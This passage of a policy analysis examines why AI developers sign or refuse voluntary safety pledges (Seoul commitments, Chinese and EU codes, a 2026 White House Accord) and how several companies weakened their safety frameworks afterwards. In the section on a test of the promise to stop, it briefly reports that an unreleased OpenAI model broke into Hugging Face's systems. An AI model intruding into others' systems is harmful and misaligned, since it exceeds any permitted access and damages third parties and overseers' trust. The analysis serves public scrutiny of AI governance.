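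The follow-up makes the Chinese commitments slightly stricter than Seoul's in one respect. CAICT asked the signatories how they had organised their safety teams and what data they used to test for safety, and it pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as examples. A company that doesn't answer faces no penalty, but the request came from a body close to its regulator. Singer also notes that recommendations from the alliance's working groups in 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese developer may therefore sign such a pledge because it expects a law and wants to help shape it, or because it does not want to annoy the ministry, and neither reason applies to an invitation from London.

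In July 2025 CAICT and several partners presented a revised version with more on international cooperation and frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from this second round. DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence that it withdrew, because the revised text may have been a plan for further work that companies had not yet had a chance to sign. In February 2026 China Daily, summarising that year's International AI Safety Report, still gave the number of companies as 17. The alliance has led a separate pledge on AI agents, which 13 Chinese companies signed, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

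### Why these twenty?

The list may mainly reflect whom the hosts invited. Fourteen of the sixteen first signatories had attended the Bletchley summit, compared with two of the seven developers missing from the list, as we would expect if the hosts mostly invited companies they already knew. But invitations can't explain the whole list. Tencent and Alibaba knew the hosts and did not sign, while Zhipu.ai signed without attending either summit. Nvidia attended Bletchley, was missing from the list in May 2024 and joined nine months later. Something other than contact with the hosts must have changed, though it may only be that someone asked Nvidia to sign.

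Ties to the host governments explain less. Four other South Korean companies signed only the business pledge, and Naver and Samsung had both already attended the Bletchley summit. Holding the summit in Seoul may still have helped to bring those two in, since neither is among the world's leading developers of large models. Britain presumably had the most influence over British companies, but none signed. Stability AI, a London developer best known for image generation, attended Bletchley but did not sign. A company evidently didn't need its own government to sign, since Zhipu.ai signed even though China's government declined to sign the Seoul Declaration, the statement that governments made at the same summit.

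A company with customers in many countries might sign to reassure them. Most of the Western signatories sell worldwide, but so do Apple, Alibaba and ByteDance, which did not sign. Zhipu.ai, which did, was strong at home, where Singer ranks it third among suppliers of language models to Chinese businesses. Perhaps foreign sales matter only for AI services, not for phones or video apps. That would fit MiniMax, a signatory whose chatbot apps have many users abroad. But no large buyer of AI seems to require a Seoul signature, whereas Iraqi guard companies joined ICoCA because oil companies put membership in their tenders. Anyone can also download DeepSeek's models without signing a contract, so many of its foreign users have no occasion to ask whether it signed the commitments.

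G42 may have signed to reassure Microsoft rather than customers. Microsoft had announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 a month before the summit, and American officials had worried about G42's links to China. A public promise to manage severe risks would have been useful, though G42 has not given this as its reason.

Recognition is a better explanation than sales for why the lesser-known companies signed. A company that few people have heard of gains more from being named beside OpenAI and Google, and under the definition of frontier AI it may also have less to do in return. The statements in the British announcement partly support this. The Technology Innovation Institute's chief executive was delighted to join "the other global AI players", and G42 was proud to join "this coalition of companies", while OpenAI and Microsoft mentioned safety work they had already begun. However, these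 are polite remarks for a press release, where companies rarely say that they signed for publicity.

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign in 2024, though they were little known abroad and should have been among the keenest to join if recognition were enough of a reason. Their absence makes sense only if nobody invited them or if the Chinese government's attitude mattered more. Companies can also gain recognition by signing without doing anything afterwards. As of November 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had published a safety framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

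Companies that have signed a pledge at home might see no need to sign a foreign one. Fourteen of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese commitments have not signed Seoul's, and Apple signed only the American ones. But the Chinese companies' pledges and Apple's came after the Seoul summit, so they can't explain why these companies didn't sign in May 2024 unless the companies already knew the pledges were coming. They might explain why so few have joined since.

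Other companies seem to have treated a domestic pledge as a first step. MiniMax and 01.ai signed the Chinese commitments on 24 December 2024 and appeared on the Seoul list about six weeks later. Of the nine American companies among the first sixteen signatories, all but xAI had signed the White House commitments in 2023. When a company has already made a similar promise at home, its lawyers have less new text to review, and a Chinese company also has some assurance that its government won't object.

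Fear of a new law, which helped explain the chemical industry's programme, probably mattered little at Seoul. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments, the ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). Developers may still have been thinking of laws in Brussels or Washington.

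### How much can twenty names prove?

Six of the seven absent developers in the table are Chinese. Nearly every explanation predicts that Chinese companies would be less likely to sign. The hosts knew fewer of them, their government was less friendly with the hosts, they sold fewer AI services in the West, and they later had a pledge of their own. As evidence for any one explanation, the six absences are therefore closer to one observation than to six. The seventh absent company is Apple, and a single exception is compatible with each explanation.

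The result also depends on which non-signatories are counted. Fourteen of the sixteen signatories attended Bletchley, compared with two of seven non-signatories. If attendance were unrelated to signing, a gap at least that large would occur by chance only about 1 percent of the time. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Databricks and Stability AI also attended Bletchley and had built their own language models, but did not sign. Including them brings attendance among non-signatories to six of eleven, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time. Whether these four belong in the comparison depends on how capable a developer must be before its absence from the list of signatories is surprising, and reasonable people could disagree about that.

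The companies did not decide independently. The same two governments recruited the first sixteen for the same announcement, and some may have agreed only because they heard that a rival had. If three companies signed because OpenAI did, counting all four as separate evidence for any motive would overstate what is known.

The biggest unknown is how many companies the hosts asked to sign. If officials approached 16 companies and all agreed, the list would show whom the officials chose but not what kind of company refuses. If they approached 40 and 24 declined, researchers could compare those 24 with the companies that signed. The two governments presumably still have their invitations and the replies. When MLex asked the British technology ministry for comment on the four additions in February 2025, the ministry did not answer.

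## What did the Seoul signatories do after signing?

Eight of the twenty signatories still had not published the promised safety framework in December 2025, but they remained listed as signatories. Several of the others weakened the commitments in their frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that is also in the Seoul text.

### Who published a framework?

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the published frameworks and the signatories that have not yet published one. METR is an American organisation that tests AI models, and it proposed such frameworks in 2023.

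| Signatory | First framework | Out by the Paris summit? | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite under way in August 2026 |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.0, 2025 |
| Magic | July 2024 | Yes | No revision listed in December 2025 |
| Naver | 2024 | Yes | No revision listed in December 2025 |
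| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | No revision listed in December 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025, as a draft | Draft only | Final version, August 2025 |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Unclear | No revision listed in December 2025 |
| IBM | Only a summary of its existing practices | No | Same in December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | Only a framework for AI on its devices | No | Same in December 2025 |
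| 01.ai, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu.ai | None | No | None in December 2025 |

METR puts IBM and Samsung in a separate category, while *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts eight signatories as having broken their promise. The stricter count of eight seems right, because the companies promised a framework for severe risks. Some of the eight may have published one during 2026.

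The deadline made the least difference to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which already had frameworks. OpenAI (2025) reported on its commitments three days before the Paris summit, citing its December 2023 framework and saying it would revise it later in the year.

The deadline probably mattered more to the others. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) found only four companies with a framework that met its definition. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the twelve frameworks appeared in 2025, most of them in the days before the February summit. EU duties for developers of general-purpose models began only in August 2025, so they don't explain the rush.

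Two of the companies without a framework, Inflection and 01.ai, may have little to put in one. Inflection had already lost most of its staff when it signed. 01.ai reportedly stopped training very large models of its own at the start of 2025, about a month before it appeared on the list of signatories. Both still owe a framework, but the lack of one makes hardly anyone less safe. The missing frameworks from Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu.ai matter more, because all three companies kept developing large models.

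### What do the frameworks promise?

In December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* checked which frameworks contain the thresholds and promises to stop that the Seoul text requires. That month, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Company | Sets capability thresholds | Says when it would halt deployment | Says when it would halt development | SaferAI score |
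|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 34% |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | 33% |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | 20% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
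| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

Only six of the twenty signatories had therefore published a framework with all three elements. Even this count is generous, because it includes companies that leave themselves a choice about whether to pause. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" in their provisions on pausing.

SaferAI's 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. They cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. Firm promises score higher than vague ones. The median score was 18 percent, but a company that copied the best provision any rival had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, so immature science can't be the only reason for the low scores.

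Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50 percent for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. Nine scored zero for looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. None reached 25 percent for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

These percentages don't measure how much of the Seoul promise a company has kept. Nuclear operators developed their practices over decades, and most of those practices aren't in the Seoul text. SaferAI also scored only what companies promised in their frameworks, so a careful company with a short document scores worse than a careless one with a long document. For example, xAI promised to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on them.

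The ranking also depends on the method. SaferAI gives Meta 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looks at more than the frameworks and gives Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### Do early signatories keep their promises better?

The White House commitments of 2023 are a better test of this than the Seoul list, because companies signed them in three groups. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. They answered them for 16 companies, using only what each had published by the end of 2024.

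On average, companies satisfied 53 percent of the questions, ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple signed alone in July 2024.

Earlier signatories scored higher, but probably not because they signed early. Both 2023 groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the first had only a small advantage in time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. Six of the first seven also belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments, and no later signatory did. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37 percent, about the same as the weaker companies in the second group. This single case is weak evidence that resources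 or the association mattered more than the signing date.

The method gives companies no credit for measures they don't disclose. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and the average was about 17 percent. Some may protect those files well and prefer not to describe how. Scores can also be too high. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92 percent, partly because half of the companies had no audio or image models and automatically received full scores.

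Eight companies with a Seoul framework appear in both studies, which rank them in nearly the same order. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both rankings, with Nvidia and Cohere last. The main exception is Meta, which SaferAI ranks higher than the other study does. A company's size and its attitude to safety may therefore matter more than which pledge it signed. But both studies score public documents, which favors companies that publish more.

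### How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks

OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its safety framework made some promises firmer and others weaker. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model with "High" capability, and also during the development of one with "Critical" capability. OpenAI also promised separate reports on its safeguards. The framework no longer covers the risk that models could manipulate people's opinions, which OpenAI left to its other policies. A new clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk.

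OpenAI said it wanted to focus on the most important risks and to test models that it now improves more often. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts disagreed about the changes, and that OpenAI had said it would release nothing above "medium" risk.

The Seoul text seems to allow OpenAI to add the clause about rivals, because OpenAI published its reasons. Using the clause would be harder to defend, because the Seoul promise to stop makes no exception for what rivals have released. OpenAI could avoid this problem by raising its own threshold first.

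Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework is vaguer than version 2.0 in several places. Version 2.0 gave a doubling of the 2020 to 2024 pace as an example of AI speeding up AI research dangerously, while version 3.0 mentions only a substantial acceleration. The new version also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and lets the company justify releasing a model by how little risk it adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

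xAI's draft of February 2025 promised that outside experts would test its safeguards by attacking them. The final version of August says only that xAI may show such experts unredacted copies of its publications. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, whereas the final version says that xAI "may" do so.

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes by Google DeepMind and xAI. The companies may have good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed. But under the Seoul text, companies should give their reasons publicly, so the lack of an explanation is closer to a breach than the new wording is.

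### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities. It committed the company to pausing if a model was about to reach the next capability level and the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with leading it to develop filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company activated these filters in May 2025. In the same month, it narrowed the related security standard so that its defences against theft no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

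Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, was a much larger change. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that Anthropic moved protection against theft by hostile states from its own commitments to its industry recommendations, and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards.

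Anthropic gave its reasons at length:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models passed the quick tests for dangerous biological knowledge, but slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
- Governments had acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness.
- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible.
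- If Anthropic paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

Williams and Freund, who write for the research group GovAI, add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

In return, Anthropic promised a public Risk Report every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use. Anthropic's record of changes lists smaller revisions since then. In April 2026 the company clarified that it remains free to pause, and it later gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its board, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. A further version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), followed on 8 July.

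This revision is the hardest to reconcile with the Seoul text. Anthropic is still a signatory, so the Seoul promise to stop still applies to it. But its new policy allows a pause without promising one, so Anthropic could report that the risk from the industry is unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Changing the policy did not by itself break the Seoul promise, but releasing a model in those circumstances would if the model exceeded Anthropic's own threshold.

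Anthropic's promise was close to firm when it signed, though the company can reply that it was always conditional. Even the first version let Anthropic loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic added the much broader exception, for any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in October 2024, five months after the Seoul summit.

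Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new version but came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments and that some now consider such commitments worthless.

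### A test of the promise to stop

Outsiders can see whether a company will keep a promise to stop only when one of its models gets close to a threshold. OpenAI reached that point in August 2026, when it concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

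This is good evidence that a framework can influence a leading developer when delay is expensive. But another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that breach alone might have led to a pause. OpenAI said its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that Astra had just tested. Much of it dated from 2023, when Critical models were hypothetical, so OpenAI had good reasons to make it more precise. But a company that revises its rules as its models reach them can also make the rules easier to satisfy. Outsiders will have to compare the two versions to find out which OpenAI has done.

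### Why has nobody left?

The commitments include no procedure for removing a company, and by June 2026 none had left the UK government's list. Under the UN Global Compact's current rules, a company whose report was as overdue as those of the eight would have lost its place. The British and South Korean governments could presumably edit their own list, but they would have to admit that part of their announcement had failed.

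The companies have little reason to leave either. Suppose a company gains 1 from being on the list, loses 10 by following a strict framework and loses 1 by following a loose one. A famous company also loses 2 from bad publicity if its framework is loose, 5 if it publishes none and 6 if it resigns. A little-known company gets no bad publicity in any of these cases.

| | Little-known company | Famous company |
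|---|---|---|
| Follows a strict framework | −9 | −9 |
| Follows a loose framework | 0 | −2 |
| Publishes nothing | 1 | −4 |
| Leaves | 0 | −6 |

A little-known company does best by publishing nothing and a famous one by loosening its framework, so both remain signatories. The signatories roughly followed this pattern, but Mistral and Magic are exceptions. Mistral has published nothing although it is well known, and Magic published early despite being obscure.

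The example also suggests that the first departures would come if an outside body rejected loose frameworks and removed any company without an acceptable one. The famous company would then lose 9 by adopting an acceptable framework and 6 by leaving, so it would leave. The absence of resignations is therefore poor evidence that the signatories are satisfied with what they promised. The banks in the climate alliance faced lawsuits if they stayed, but nobody seems to have threatened an AI developer for being on the Seoul list.

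### What publication made possible

Defenders of the commitments can reply that a weak framework is better than none, because outsiders can check it. Stelling and colleagues could show how xAI had weakened its promises only because the company had published both its draft and final frameworks. Because the draft was public, they could also point out that Grok 4 exceeded hacking thresholds that xAI had set there and then left out of the final version.

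Lawmakers have also drawn on the frameworks. California's law SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for violating it. The EU's code for general-purpose AI requires signatories to give theirs to the EU's AI Office. Anthropic says that its policy and similar ones helped inform such rules, and Williams and Freund also call the frameworks a foundation for them. The Seoul commitments are only partly responsible, because the three best-known frameworks would have existed without them. But most of the others appeared around the deadline, and a legislature can more easily require something that a dozen companies already do.

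Legal force may also make companies more careful about what they promise, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to keep, as with the online platforms in Europe. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) explains that its version, from May, covers the new legal requirements, while its older framework includes practices that go beyond them. This split lets a company keep its ambitious goals separate from its enforceable promises. It may also limit fines to violations of the less ambitious document, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation under California's law.

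## Why do AI developers sign one pledge and refuse another?

Meta signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but refused to sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI fourteen months later. Microsoft signed both, but in September 2026 it stayed out of a White House accord that Meta's chief executive had reportedly drafted. A company's general attitude to safety therefore can't fully explain which pledges it signs. The terms, the sponsor or the legal consequences must matter too.

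### The same companies, four pledges

| Company | White House commitments, 2023 (national) | Seoul commitments, 2024 (international) | EU code for general-purpose AI, 2025 (regional) | White House Accord, 2026 (national) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| xAI | Not signed | Signed | Safety chapter only | Signed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed |
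| Nvidia | Signed | Signed in 2025 | Not signed | Signed |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Signed | Signed | Signed | Attended the lunch, did not sign |
| Cohere, IBM | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Mistral AI | Not signed | Signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Inflection AI | Signed | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
| Aleph Alpha | Not signed | Not signed | Signed | Not signed |
| Apple | Signed in 2024 | Not signed | Not signed | Not signed |

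The first group of companies to sign the White House AI commitments included Google and Meta (Federal Times, *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards*, 2023). The second included Nvidia, IBM and Cohere (The Verge, *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*). xAI was just starting up when the first group signed.

All six signatories of the 2026 Accord are American, so it falls outside the definition of an international regime, although a national pledge can have foreign members, such as the Canadian company Cohere. The Accord is still useful for comparison because all six had also signed at Seoul.

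Absence from the EU code is better evidence of a choice than absence from the Seoul list, because developers don't need an invitation to sign the code. They email a form to the European Commission, which set no deadline. None of the seven developers discussed earlier as missing from the Seoul list (Alibaba, Apple, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Tencent) has signed the code either, so a lack of invitations is a less convincing explanation for why they stay out in general. Some of them may sell too little AI in Europe for the code to matter to them.

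The Accord is at the other extreme, because the executives agreed to it over lunch at the White House. It is unclear whether anybody offered it to Cohere, IBM or Mistral, so their absence is almost no evidence of what they wanted.

### What does signing the EU code buy?

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. Article 53 requires them to document their models and to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties to assess and reduce severe risks, but only for the most advanced models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission planned to start enforcing them a year later, according to Claims Journal's *EU Code of Practice to Help Form AI Rules* (2025). Fines for breaching them can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,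 whichever is higher.

A developer has these duties whether or not it signs the code, but signing gives it a ready-made way to show that it meets them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the one on safety and security corresponds to Article 55. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission will mainly check whether signatories follow the code. A company that hasn't signed has to devise its own proof and persuade the Commission to accept it. A company that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit of signing for that chapter.

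Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The law firm William Fry wrote in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Commission would treat signatories that initially fell short as acting in good faith, and thought this put companies outside the code at an immediate disadvantage. But the Commission did not plan to fine anybody before August 2026, so the difference in the first year was probably small.

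This easier route to compliance is a club good, which the Commission can withhold from companies that don't sign. The governments behind the Seoul commitments had nothing similar to offer, because they had no law for signatories to comply with.

An invented example shows how a developer might decide. The right-hand column includes the cost of extra scrutiny.

| Chapter | Cost of following the code | Cost of proving compliance another way |
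|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 4 | 3 |
| Copyright | 8 | 5 |
| Safety and security | 4 | 7 |
| All three | 16 | 15 |

If the developer had to accept the whole code or none of it, it would refuse, because the total is 15 for refusing and 16 for signing. If it can choose by chapter, it signs only the safety chapter, for a total of 3 + 5 + 4 = 12. Letting companies choose therefore gets the Commission a signature it would otherwise have lost.

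Partial signing can also reduce the support the Commission gets. If following the copyright chapter cost 6 instead of 8, the whole code would cost 14. A developer would then sign all of it if the only alternative were signing nothing, but it would still sign only the safety chapter if it could choose chapters.

### Meta refuses and xAI signs one chapter

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the EU's AI code. According to Euronews, he said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. Two other large companies, the chip equipment maker ASML and the aircraft maker Airbus, had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*.

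Kaplan complains of legal uncertainty, while the Commission offers legal certainty as the main reason to sign. Both could be right, because a signatory knows that the Commission will judge it by the code but may not know what a vaguely worded measure requires. Online platforms made the same complaint when they cut their promises under the EU's disinformation code.

At the end of July, xAI agreed to only the safety chapter. In a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), xAI called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach". It must now show in some other way that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. The safety chapter was also the closest to what xAI had promised at Seoul, so it may have required the least new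 work.

Meta could have done the same if copyright had been its only objection. It had signed at Seoul and published a safety framework, so the safety chapter was not entirely new to it either.

A company's public complaints are a poor predictor of whether it will sign. Google signed the whole code while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sounded more positive beforehand. He said Microsoft would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

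Meta risked little by refusing to sign the EU's AI code of practice in July 2025. The Commission's reply was mild. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that companies outside the code would have to show "other means of compliance" and might face more scrutiny, according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. Another statement called the code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark". The threat of scrutiny had little force while enforcement was a year away, and Meta could still sign later.

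Meta doesn't seem to have changed its mind. Neither it nor Nvidia is among the full signatories on the newer version of the European Commission's list, and xAI has still signed only the safety chapter. The newer version has 21 full signatories, down from 28 in the older one. Only one of the 21, AI Studio Delta, is new, so eight companies have gone from the list.

All eight are little-known organisations, such as Lawise and Cyber Institute. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed them because they don't develop general-purpose models and so had no duties for the code to cover. Removal seems more likely, because a developer with such duties would usually lose a benefit by leaving.

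### The White House Accord

Donald Trump and representatives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

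The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- **Internal controls** should monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking into other systems.
- **An internal team** should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
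- **An external auditor** or evaluator should assess the controls independently.
- **An independent committee of the board** should oversee the work and receive reports from the teams and the auditors.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four layers includes a risk threshold or a promise to stop, though the same six companies had accepted both at Seoul. However, the Accord calls for an outside auditor, which the Seoul text does not.

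Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the six companies had already adopted several of the Accord's practices. Like the founders of the Seoul commitments, the Accord's drafters chose a standard that the best-known members already partly met.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appears to have been the main drafter of the pledge. The news site Semafor first reported his role in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). According to *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests.

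Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting. They described Zuckerberg as the chief architect, although two of them said Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico. The sources are anonymous, but the story is fairly credible because two news organisations reported it.

The Accord originally had no dates. The White House announced some on 3 December 2026 after meeting the six companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

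| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The dates make it easier for outsiders to notice a company that does nothing. But the pledges remain voluntary, and a company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because no date is set for finishing the audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Missing a deadline carries no clear penalty, and the White House hasn't defined the "critical areas" that the controls should cover (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six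 Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

### Why did Microsoft and Amazon stay out?

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Their reasons are unclear. Neither seems to have joined in the next two months, since the White House named only the original six when it announced the deadlines in December.

The companies may not have signed on the day because they had too little time. They had less than a week between the state dinner and the lunch, and Bezos, who stopped being Amazon's chief executive in 2021, may not have been the right person to sign for it. This explanation gets weaker with each month that passes, and Google, Meta and Nvidia, which are also large listed companies, signed at once.

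Another possibility is that Microsoft and Amazon saw the Accord as a matter for the developers whose models they sell. Microsoft has long sold OpenAI's models and Amazon sells Anthropic's, and both developers signed. But Microsoft and Amazon also build their own models and had signed at Seoul as developers. Nvidia signed the Accord even though it makes most of its money from chips.

Microsoft and Amazon may also lose little by staying out. According to Faisal, the government's task force will communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Both companies belonged to it when they carried out their 2023 commitments. If they are still members, they may hear about much of the task force's work without accepting an auditor.

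### Strictness, law, sponsor or authorship?

A single scale of strictness cannot explain why Meta signed the Accord but not the EU code, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse. If each company signed every pledge up to some limit of strictness, any company that signed the stricter of the two would have signed the other as well.

The terms could still matter if the same term burdens one company much more than another. Microsoft might object more to an independent board committee than to copyright rules, while Meta might object more to the copyright rules. But this explanation can fit any pattern of signatures unless somebody measures those burdens separately.

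xAI offers the cleanest evidence that terms matter. All three chapters of the EU code had the same sponsor and came out of the same drafting process, and each brought the same kind of legal benefit. xAI accepted one and rejected two, and it named copyright as a reason. Its choice is hard to explain without the content of the chapters.

The legal benefit explains membership of the EU code better than membership of the other pledges. Thirteen of the code's 21 full signatories have signed none of the other three pledges, and many of them are small European developers that have duties under the AI Act but few lawyers to work out how to prove compliance on their own. None of the seven Seoul signatories from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates signed the code, perhaps because they do less business in Europe. But Meta does a great deal of business there and refused to sign. Most of the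 large American developers signed the other pledges even though those offered no legal protection.

The sponsor's identity seems to matter less than one might expect. In March 2026 Microsoft and Amazon both signed a pledge at Trump's White House to cover the electricity costs of their own data centres, so they can't have had a general objection to signing things there. The Decoder's *Tech giants make non-binding White House pledge* lists Google, Meta, Oracle, xAI and OpenAI as the other signatories. Microsoft also agreed to let the administration test early versions of its models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

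Party politics doesn't explain much either. Anthropic signed under Joe Biden and again under Trump, although Trump's supporters had often attacked its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the EU code, which may have made it easier for Meta to refuse, but Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed anyway. Meta doesn't simply sign for Washington and refuse Brussels, since six months earlier it had kept most of its promises under the EU's disinformation code, when Microsoft dropped more than half of its own.

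Meta's and Nvidia's choices fit well with the explanation that companies are more likely to sign pledges they helped write. Both helped write the Accord and signed it, and neither has signed the EU code. Thirteen independent experts wrote that code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Model developers were among the stakeholders, but none of them controlled the text.

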